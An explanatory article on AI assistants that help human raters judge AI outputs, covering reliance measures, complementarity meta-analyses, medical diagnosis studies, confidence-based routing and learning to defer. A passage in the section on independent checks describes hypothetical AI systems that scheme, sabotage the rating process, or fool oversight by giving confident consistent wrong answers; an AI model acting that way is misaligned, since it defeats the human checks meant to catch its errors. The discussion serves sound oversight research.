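# AI Tools That Support Human Evaluation: Interface and Workflow Design

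## What supporting an evaluator means, and how success is measured

AI tools that support human evaluation help a person judge whether a statement is true, whether a piece of work is good, or whether an AI system has done what someone asked. The person is the evaluator and the tool is the assistant. The evaluator gives the final answer, however much of the work the assistant does. An AI judge, by contrast, is an AI system that gives the rating itself. Researchers study these tools in human-computer interaction, which has decades of experience with people who work alongside automation, and in AI safety, which needs reliable human judgements of what AI systems produce.

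Checking facts in a chatbot's replies is a typical use of these tools. A rater (an evaluator whom a company pays to label AI outputs) reads one sentence and decides whether it is accurate. For example, the sentence might state that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 as the longest bridge in the world. The rater could search the web unaided, or an assistant could run the searches and list the results. The assistant could also pick out quotations, including one that describes the bridge's main span as the longest of any suspension bridge at the time, and explain how they bear on the sentence. Or it could give only a verdict, such as "accurate", perhaps with a confidence of 65%. That verdict would be wrong, because the Bay Bridge, which had opened nearby the year before, was longer overall. A rater who reads the quotation may notice the word "suspension" and question the claim, but the verdict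 alone doesn't include that clue.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant of this kind built at Google DeepMind. It breaks a sentence into separate factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and rates the sentence. Each step produces separate text, so the researchers could show some raters only the search results and others the quotations, the reasoning, the verdict or the confidence score.

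### The stages of a judgement

These displays automate different parts of the rater's job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) provide a model for describing such differences, which applies to human operators of any system. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can decide separately how far to automate each stage. In the bridge example, the search gathers information, comparing the quotations with the sentence is the analysis, and the rating is the decision. The action is whatever follows from the rating, such as adding it to a training dataset.

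A tool can therefore automate one stage and leave the next to the person. An evidence-only display, which shows sources and quotations without the assistant's reasoning or verdict, automates only the gathering of evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three such divisions of labour. Their participants judged whether answers that an AI had extracted from science news articles were correct; on average, 30% were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant, and a third read an explanation that an AI had been prompted to write as a justification of the answer. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People judged about as well with the paragraphs as with the full article, but those who read the explanations caught fewer of the errors.

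The stages affect each other, though. Picking three paragraphs already requires a judgement about what is relevant, and if a program does the picking, the evaluator may never see what it left out. Irons and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people who worked from retrieved passages missed more key information than people who searched the whole text. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation in general changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A rater with an assistant may have to check the assistant's work as well as the chatbot's.

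### Why AI developers need human ratings

AI developers depend on human ratings at several points. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, raters compare or score a model's outputs. Developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, then adjust the original model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. If raters consistently make the same mistake, the model learns to produce the outputs they wrongly prefer. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives the example of reward models that score longer answers above better ones. Developers also use human ratings to test models and monitor them in use. Where AI judges do much of the rating, people still supply the labels used to train and check those judges.

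All of this assumes that the raters can tell good work from bad. Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, is the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably check alone. The plan's target is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the reasons behind an output and had unlimited time to reflect. Its example is a contract of several thousand pages, which would take even expert lawyers a very long time to verify. If a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly decide whether those lines are at fault. This helps only with the flaws that the second AI finds. The plan also warns that a rater who receives the answer along with a persuasive explanation may end up always deferring to the assistant, in which case the human check adds nothing.

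### Reliance and complementarity

Researchers distinguish over-reliance, which means accepting the assistant's view when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring that view when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the assistant only when it is right, which requires the evaluator to tell in each case whether it is.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior, and a person can have one without the other. A bank customer may distrust an adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and concluded that questions about trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. An evaluator can report high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with them.

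Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property, which a team has if its error on a set of cases is lower than both the person's and the AI's. This is a harder test than whether the AI helps the person. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls passing the easier test "augmentation" and passing the harder one "synergy", and cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which the average team achieved augmentation but not synergy.

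### Two measures of reliance

To find out whether an evaluator relies on an assistant appropriately, an experimenter needs to know what the evaluator would have answered without it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore have people answer once unaided, then again after seeing the AI's advice. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, because when the two agree and the person keeps the answer, the experimenter can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

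The remaining cases give two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and an evaluator who always chose the right answer in these cases would score 1 on both.

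In a hypothetical test, a person and an AI each judge whether 100 claims are true or false. Both are right on 58 claims, only the AI on 22, only the person on 12, and neither on 8, so the person alone scores 70 and the AI alone scores 80. The example assumes that the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Person's final answer | Claims | Outcome |
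|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | Agreement |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 7 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Correct answer kept |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Agreement on a wrong answer |

The person switches to the AI's answer on 15 of the 22 claims where only the AI was right, so relative AI reliance is 0.68. The person keeps their own answer on 7 of the 12 claims where only they were right, so relative self-reliance is 0.58. Final accuracy is 58 + 15 + 7 = 80, which is ten points higher than the person's alone but no higher than the AI's alone.

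At least one of the two had the right answer on 92 claims, so siding with the right party every time would have yielded 92 correct answers, 12 more than the AI alone. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of gap complementarity potential and distinguishes it from the effect that a team actually realises, which here is zero. The paper also allows for discussion or a second look to produce a right answer that neither party had at the start, which could recover some of the remaining 8 claims.

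### What average accuracy hides

Evaluators can reach a final accuracy of 80 in very different ways. One who accepts every answer the AI gives also scores 80, with relative AI reliance of 1 and relative self-reliance of 0. Another scores 80 by keeping all 12 of their own correct answers but switching on only 10 of the 22 claims where the AI could have corrected them. The first needs help spotting the AI's errors and the second needs reasons to accept correction, but a designer who sees only the final accuracy cannot tell which problem to work on.

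The average can also hide harm. In the example, the rise from 70 to 80 is what remains after subtracting five claims that the person had right and then got wrong because of the assistant. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind describes this pattern in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*. Assisted raters look better overall, but when the AI is wrong they do worse than they would have done alone. The size of this harm depends on how often the AI is wrong, so a tool that looks good on a test set where the AI makes few mistakes may do badly on a harder set, even if people use it in the same way.

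Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment found a change in reliance that barely showed in average accuracy. Two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a small text classifier typical of the time. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong on half of them. Some participants also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the classifier. Final accuracy was 53.9% without the highlighting and 56.3% with it, a difference that chance could explain. Relative AI reliance, however, rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, which was just significant, while relative self-reliance stayed at around 70%. The highlighting seems to have helped people accept correction without making them noticeably easier to mislead. Average trust did not reflect this change, at 4.4 or 4.5 on a seven-point scale in both groups.

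A single score for appropriate reliance can also mislead. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised such a score. People followed correct AI advice more often with explanations (74.6% of the time) than without them (69.9%), but there was no detectable change in how often they overrode wrong advice (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without). The paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The explanations may only have made people somewhat more willing to agree with the AI.

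### When a person adds to a stronger AI

In the example, the team ties with the AI at 80 because the person overrides seven of the AI's errors and seven of its correct answers. Each overridden error gains the team one claim on the AI, and each overridden correct answer loses it one. When the person and the AI agree, the team gives the AI's answer, so those claims don't affect the difference. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that if the AI is more accurate than the person and the person leaves agreed answers alone, the team outperforms both exactly when the person overrides more AI errors than correct answers.

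This makes a better AI harder to improve on. Suppose a new model is the only one right on 30 claims, and the evaluator is now the only one right on 4. If the evaluator still accepted 0.68 of the AI's correct answers and overrode 0.58 of its errors on these claims, they would override about 2 errors and reject 9 or 10 correct answers. The team would finish about seven claims behind the AI, although the evaluator's skill at telling good advice from bad had not changed.

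Campagner and colleagues tested the rule on seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Clinicians with AI advice outperformed both unaided clinicians and the AI in only three. In one of the other four, 12 radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI. They were right 76% of the time unaided and 77% with advice, while the AI was right 80% of the time. On roughly 95% of the readings, the radiologist, the AI or both had the right answer. The radiologists overrode 202 of the AI's errors but also rejected 238 of its correct answers.

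The four failures seem to have come mostly from clinicians relying too little on the AI. According to the paper's own counts, clinicians in all four cases kept about 85% to 91% of their correct first answers when the AI was wrong, but switched only 16% to 41% of the time when they had started wrong and the AI was right. The paper instead attributes the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it. Warnings about over-reliance may be sensible elsewhere, but they would have been the wrong remedy in these clinics.

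### Limits of the measures

Studies measure over-reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used the older approach, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. In the 100-claim example, the AI is wrong on 20 claims and the person ends up agreeing with it on 13, so this method gives 65%. Schemmer and colleagues' method counts only the 12 of those 20 claims that the person first had right. The person switched to the AI's wrong answer on 5 of them, which gives 42%. The 65% figure is useful to a developer who wants to know how many AI errors get past the rater. The 42% figure better reflects the assistant's design because it measures only how often the rater gives up a correct answer after seeing the AI's advice. Another scheme calls a switch to the correct answer "beneficial over-reliance". Plain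 accuracy was still the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies.

Recording a first answer also changes the task, because people have to commit to an answer before they see any help. Jain and colleagues instead compared assisted raters with a separate unassisted group on the same sentences, and counted it as over-reliance when the assisted group did worse on sentences the assistant had got wrong. This method keeps the ordinary workflow intact, but it doesn't show which individual answers the assistant changed.

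Reliance is also hard to measure with an evidence-only display, because there is no verdict for the rater to accept or reject. Jain and colleagues still sorted the sentences by the assistant's verdict, even for raters who never saw it. They acknowledge that this is a weakness, because an assistant can reach a wrong verdict and still find useful evidence. In the bridge example, the assistant's verdict was wrong, but the quotation contained the correction. A rater who does well on such a sentence may have relied heavily and appropriately on the assistant.

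All these measures also require a known correct answer. Jain and colleagues used answers from especially careful human raters. Bridgers describes the arrangement as a sandwich, in which the assistant is more accurate than ordinary raters but less accurate than expert fact-checkers, whose answers can serve as the standard. Amplified oversight is ultimately meant for work that no expert can reliably check. Developers will have no such standard for that work, so they will have to choose a design based on how it performed on easier problems.

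## Reasons to support human judgement, and the case for automating it

In the main test by Jain and colleagues, the AI judge rated 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while unaided raters averaged 75.1%. A developer who wanted only the most accurate ratings for the money might reasonably drop the raters. Those who would keep them claim that a person makes the final ratings more accurate, provides an independent check on the AI, and makes the decision legitimate. These three claims are often treated as one, but a person could do any one of these things without doing the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

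### Different errors

Jain and colleagues expect people to stay useful partly because AI is uneven: it can be better than people in a field overall and still do worse on certain problems. In their data, for example, the AI judge had low confidence in 280 of the 1,918 sentences. It was right on only 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of several unaided raters was right on 71.3%. On the remaining sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the raters about 82%. Using the raters' answers for the 280 and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

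So people did improve accuracy here, adding about 30 correct answers. The gain is larger than chance would explain, but it may be smaller on new sentences because the researchers chose the cut-off for "low confidence" on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. Raters got through about 25 sentences an hour, and each majority vote drew on 5.5 ratings on average, so the 280 sentences needed about 60 hours of rating, or two hours for each extra correct answer. The AI judge ran 50 times on every sentence, which costs money but requires no rating time from people.

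Two hours may be reasonable for a correct label in a safety test, but far too long for one of a million training examples. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows which sentences to give to people. If the raters had judged everything, accuracy would have been 80.6%, well below the AI's.

### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), examined whether people usually add accuracy. The researchers started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several conditions, so the analysis covers 370 effect sizes.

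The effect sizes are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. A g of 0.5 means that one group's average score was half a standard deviation higher than the other's. Dividing by the standard deviation puts accuracy, error rates and quality scores on one scale.

People with AI did clearly better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). The result reverses when the comparison is with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better:

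| Experiments included | g against the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Most evaluation counts as deciding. A rater who marks a sentence accurate or inaccurate, for example, is choosing between fixed options. About 85% of the effect sizes came from deciding tasks. Writing comments on an essay would count as creating. With only 34 effect sizes, the gain for creating tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creating and deciding tasks was statistically significant.

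Whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone mattered more than the type of task. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy (73%) on different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In classifying photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, better than either alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The two results fit that explanation but don't test it, since the tasks differed in other ways.

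This is a problem for amplified oversight, which is meant for tasks that AI does better than people. For instance, people working with an AI that critiques computer code did not beat the AI critic alone on every measure. But the 2024 analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help, and some oversight work may be of that kind. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, and their average result was positive (0.22) but too uncertain to rely on.

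Results also varied widely around the averages, mostly because of real differences between experiments. Showing the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is lower than the −0.23 found in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it is not good evidence of a decline. It does suggest that more capable AI has not removed the problem.

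Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone. The other experiments can show that AI helped people, but not whether the people were needed. Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Explanations were associated with a larger improvement over the person alone, unlike in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses, because experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the systems tested were probably older than those now in use.

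### The example of medical diagnosis

Medicine provides some of the clearest recent evidence of AI outperforming people who decide alone. MAI-DxO, a system built by Microsoft, works through a simulated case step by step, asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

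*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised an earlier version of the study because its 21 generalist physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues, which they would have in practice. The new results partly address this objection. Access to reference works raised the physicians' score by 14 points, but they still scored 47 points below the AI. Microsoft still did not test teams of specialists, and simulated cases can't show how patients would have fared.

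Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians working alone, and the reported results include no group of physicians who used it. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI can beat an unaided generalist on these cases, but it doesn't show whether a physician working with the AI would do better or worse than the AI alone. MAI-DxO was right on about 252 of the 304 complex cases, so a physician who reviewed its answers would have only about 52 errors to correct and could wrongly overrule some of the correct diagnoses. Improving on the AI may be difficult, but finding out would require an experiment. Microsoft's planned hospital study in Boston wouldn't answer the question either, because researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

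*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language model* (2025) describes an experiment with AMIE, a language model that Google adapted for diagnosis. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases, using either AMIE or search engines and standard medical resources. Those with AMIE produced more comprehensive lists of possible diagnoses. AMIE alone included the correct diagnosis among its first ten suggestions about 59% of the time, compared with about 52% for the clinicians who used it. On this measure, those clinicians would have done better to accept AMIE's list unchanged.

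Medical advice has so far favoured using AI to support clinicians' judgement rather than replace it. In another *Science* study, summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), OpenAI's o1 model consistently outperformed physicians, including on real emergency department cases. The summary still advises clinicians to use such models only as an adjunct until researchers have tested them prospectively, on new patients as they arrive. This caution is sensible because nobody has collected that evidence yet, but it does not show that clinicians improve the model's answers.

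### A person as an independent check

A person who is less accurate than an AI judge can still catch some of its errors. Suppose an AI judge misses 100 of 1,000 faulty answers and a person working separately misses 250. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about 25 of the same answers. If the person misses everything the AI misses, all 100 go undetected and the person has added nothing. The person will also object to some good answers, and settling the disagreements takes more time.

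The value of a human check therefore depends on how often the rater and the AI make the same errors. Jain and colleagues report that, in a second round of rating, unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time on low-confidence sentences that the AI had got right, and 61.5% of the time on those it had got wrong. The raters found the AI's errors somewhat harder, but they didn't simply repeat its mistakes. A single rater is still a weak check, since guessing between two answers would be right about half the time.

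These were also the sentences on which the AI had low confidence. Of its roughly 236 errors in the whole test, about 125 were on sentences where its confidence was higher, and a developer who sent people only the low-confidence cases would have missed those errors.

Confident errors matter most for the argument about trust. Jain and colleagues warn that future AI systems may learn to scheme, pursuing their own aims while appearing to cooperate, and may sabotage the rating process. People can scheme too, but institutions have long experience of deciding whom to trust and guarding against those who abuse that trust. A team of people and AI judges may also be harder to exploit, because an output that fools an AI judge may not fool a person.

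This argument is hypothetical, since the fact-checking experiment tested an AI that made ordinary mistakes, not one trying to mislead people. A deceptive AI judge could appear highly confident by giving the same wrong answer every time. People would be more likely to notice if they judged a random sample of its cases before seeing its answers.

A second AI might provide the check more cheaply. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents did nearly all of the work. They screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 papers for full review and extracted results from the 420 that qualified. An agent built on a different family of models then checked samples of the work and mostly agreed with it. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that this agreement does not establish accuracy, since models from different families may make similar errors. They also checked 30 papers themselves at each of three stages, in what they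 call a sanity check. A human check this small can't improve most of the individual decisions, but it can reveal an error that all of the models share.

However, the person has to remain independent in practice. A reviewer who reads the AI's verdict first may adopt its mistakes. For instance, experts who reviewed an AI agent's work leaned the same way as the agent, even though its lean was random.

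### Who decides what is good

The right answer to some questions depends partly on what people want. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on these questions. They add that human values keep changing, so AI systems are unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

The argument from human values applies when an evaluator decides whether a joke is cruel or whether a summary leaves out what matters. It doesn't apply to plain questions of fact, such as which of two bridges was longer in 1937. People as a whole may set the standard for judgements of the first kind, but an individual rater can still apply it badly. Raters can be tired, rushed or inconsistent, and they disagree with each other. An AI judge that has learned from thousands of careful judgements might predict a thoughtful panel's decision better than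 one hurried rater could.

A developer could even replace the real panel with the predicted one. But developers can only check the prediction by asking some real people, and it is least reliable in new situations, where there are no earlier judgements to learn from. So the argument from values gives people a permanent role, though not necessarily that of rating every case. They could write the criteria, judge the unfamiliar cases and test the AI judge against their own considered views. Jain and colleagues also expect that human input may shift towards writing rules for AI systems and providing the judgements that train and test AI raters.

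### Accountability and the law

Some judgements have consequences for the person judged. A student who fails a course or an applicant who doesn't get an interview may want an explanation, or to appeal to someone who can change the result. An organisation can question, retrain or dismiss an employee who judged badly, and a court can hold the organisation liable. Nobody can hold a model accountable in this way. These reasons for human judgement apply even if the AI is more accurate, so experiments on accuracy can't test them. The relevant evidence is whether the reviewer has the authority, time and information to change a decision, whether appeals succeed when they should, and whether the people affected accept the process as fair.

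Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interfaces. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating students' learning and assessing job applicants. That list would not normally cover a tool that helps raters check a chatbot's sentences.

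Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI systems that are embedded in products or serve as their safety components. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which describes the original proposal, lists human oversight among the duties that the Commission wanted to postpone.

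Article 14 requires that people can understand, override and stop a system. It doesn't require the person and the system together to be more accurate than the system alone, although Jain and colleagues call this complementarity a requirement for effective oversight under the article. A provider could comply with an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy but can halt the system when something goes badly wrong. A highly accurate team would fail the legal test if its overseer had no power to stop the system.

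Where the law or an organisation's own rules require a person to decide, it matters whether AI help improves on what the person would do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that this is a useful measure when full automation is not an option for legal, ethical or safety reasons. The results of both meta-analyses are encouraging on this measure. A grader who has to sign the mark anyway will usually do better with AI help than without it, even if the AI alone would have done better.

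### The objection from false comfort

Some critics of human oversight argue that a nominal overseer can be worse than none. For example, a reviewer who has thirty seconds for each job application, sees only the AI's score and has to explain every disagreement to a manager will accept nearly every score. The employer can still tell applicants that a person made the decision, and can blame the reviewer if something goes wrong. It may also test the AI less thoroughly because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. The problem may get worse over time if reviewers lose the skill to judge cases alone.

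One reply is that this is an argument against bad oversight. The employer could give the reviewer more time, the application itself and permission to disagree without penalty. Reviewers could also judge fewer cases, such as a random sample, more carefully instead of approving all of them. Another reply is that even an overseer who rarely changes an individual decision may notice a pattern, such as a run of rejected applicants from one school, and stop the system. Both replies are reasonable, but they describe what an overseer could do, and an employer can promise all of it without checking that it happens.

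Jain and colleagues put more weight on accuracy. They argue that if AI alone consistently outperforms people working with AI, which they consider the default outcome, there will be little reason to keep people involved in most decisions. Research on complementarity would then be one of the few technical ways to keep the human role meaningful. This claim goes further than their other arguments require. A person who adds nothing to average accuracy could still catch a deceptive AI judge or decide what should count as a good answer, though that would be a different job from approving the AI's answers one by one.

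An organisation can test whether its overseers are really checking the AI's work by planting cases with known errors among the ordinary ones. A careful reviewer will catch many of the errors that a careless one lets through. A low rate of disagreement with the AI proves little by itself, because a careful reviewer of an excellent AI and a careless reviewer of a poor one may both approve 99% of cases.

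## Choosing which cases people judge, and showing how sure the AI is

An organisation with more cases than its people can judge may let an AI judge rate most of them. Routing means deciding, for each case, whether the AI judge or a person gives the rating. In its simplest form, the AI judge rates every case, a program measures the confidence of each rating, and any case with confidence at or below a chosen threshold goes to a person. Jain and colleagues used this method to improve on the AI judge alone in the results described earlier.

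### Routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues took their 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models gave to a realistic range of user prompts. They ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence. Language models choose words partly at random, so the runs could search for different things and reach different ratings. After a program discarded runs with badly formatted output, the most common rating among the remaining runs became the AI's answer, and the share of those runs that gave that rating became its confidence.

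Suppose 48 runs pass the format check and 29 of them rate a sentence accurate. The AI's rating is then "accurate", with a confidence of 29/48, or about 0.60. This is below the researchers' threshold of 0.62, so people would judge the sentence. People would not have judged the sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, which the assistant in the earlier example wrongly rated accurate with 65% confidence.

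The human ratings came from 475 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. In this first round, they together rated all 1,918 sentences without an assistant, so the researchers could test different thresholds afterwards. For each sentence, the researchers took the most common human rating and treated a tie as "inaccurate". This raised the raters' overall accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%.

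The 280 low-confidence sentences mentioned earlier are those at or below the threshold. The gain from giving them to people is their share of all the sentences, multiplied by the difference between people's accuracy on them and the AI's:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Adding 1.6 to 87.7 gives the 89.3% that the study reports.

With a lower threshold, the AI would have kept some sentences that people judge better. Raising the threshold would have given people sentences that the AI judges better, and the advantage over the AI alone had disappeared by about 0.74. At 0.75, people would have had to rate 611 sentences, more than twice as much work.

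### When routing improves accuracy

Across all the sentences, people were 7.1 points less accurate than the AI, so routing sentences to people could help only where people were more accurate. On the low-confidence sentences, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI. Both people and the AI did worse on these sentences than they did overall, but the AI's accuracy was 27.2 points lower and people's only 9.3.

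Routing therefore helps only if the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low. If the confidence scores had been random, the 280 sentences would have been an ordinary sample. People would have been about 7 points less accurate than the AI on them, and routing would have lowered overall accuracy by about one point. People must also make different errors from the AI. If their accuracy had dropped by 27.2 points on these sentences, as the AI's did, they would have been right on only 53.4% of them, and routing would again have lowered overall accuracy by about one point.

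An AI judge's confidence scores can be well calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right, without helping to identify its errors. For example, a judge that is right 87.7% of the time and reports 87.7% confidence on every sentence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help a router choose which sentences to send to people. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls the ability to tell which particular answers are wrong "discrimination". It is commonly measured as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. In the research that the paper reviews, language models answering realistic factual questions mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85.

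At that level, catching most of the errors means checking many correct answers as well. In one of the paper's examples, a model that withholds its least confident answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% has to discard more than half of its valid answers. If people reviewed the withheld answers, they would spend much of their time confirming correct ones. The fact-checking study sent people a much smaller share of cases. They received 280 sentences, 15% of the set, which contained nearly half of the AI's errors.

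### Learning to defer

A single threshold doesn't account for differences in what people are good at. With a threshold of 62%, the AI judge keeps a question on which it has 70% confidence, even if a person would get it right 90% of the time. People also receive a question on which the AI has 55% confidence, even if they would do no better than 50%. Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that try to avoid both mistakes by estimating the person's accuracy as well as the AI's.

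Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. For each case *x*, a classifier gives an answer *h(x)*. A second component, the rejector, gives *r(x)*, which is 0 if the AI's answer stands and 1 if the case goes to a person. If *y* is the correct answer and *m* is the person's answer, training aims to minimise the expected value of

(1 − r(x)) · 1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · 1[m ≠ y]

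where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The formula counts the AI's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the person's mistakes on the cases it hands over. The best possible rule is to defer whenever the person's chance of being right is at least as high as that of the AI's most likely answer.

The hard part is estimating the person's chance of being right. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the rejector needs estimates fine enough to locate the cases where each party is better. Such estimates become harder to make as the person's expertise grows, and impossible if the person relies on information the system can't observe. For example, a doctor who has treated a patient for years may notice something that isn't in the records. That knowledge is a good reason to ask the doctor, but the system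 can't tell when it will matter.

Choosing one party also discards what the other knows, as *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates with a small artificial task. The task has four possible answers and two yes-or-no facts that help identify the right one. The AI sees one fact and the person sees the other. If the two facts together settle the answer and all four answers are equally common, each party alone is right half the time. Even a perfect router is right only 75% of the time if each party always makes the same guess about the fact it can't see. Sharing the two facts would give 100%.

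Most of these methods also treat human accuracy as fixed. Mou and colleagues cite an exercise in which 197 radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In a dataset of ordinary labelled photographs, Mou and colleagues also found nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points in the second half of their session.

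Their own system considers a person's recent record, so it can send fewer cases to someone who has started making mistakes. It consistently beat standard learning to defer, although the tests used simulated experts whose accuracy followed set patterns. In practice, the system could track a person's accuracy only on the cases it had sent them, and only after somebody had established the right answers.

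Routing itself may change how well people judge. The 71.3% in the fact-checking study came from people who saw the doubtful sentences mixed with easier ones. With routing, raters would see only the doubtful ones, which might make them more careful or tire them. The study's raters had also improved with practice by a later round, so a threshold chosen for beginners may be wrong for experienced raters.

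### Breast screening

The largest trial of a system like this, MASAI, took place in breast screening in Sweden. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. It never cleared a woman by itself, because its score decided only whether a second radiologist would read the examination.

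*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

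| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. This is close to the most this design could save, since replacing two readings with one saves 50%.

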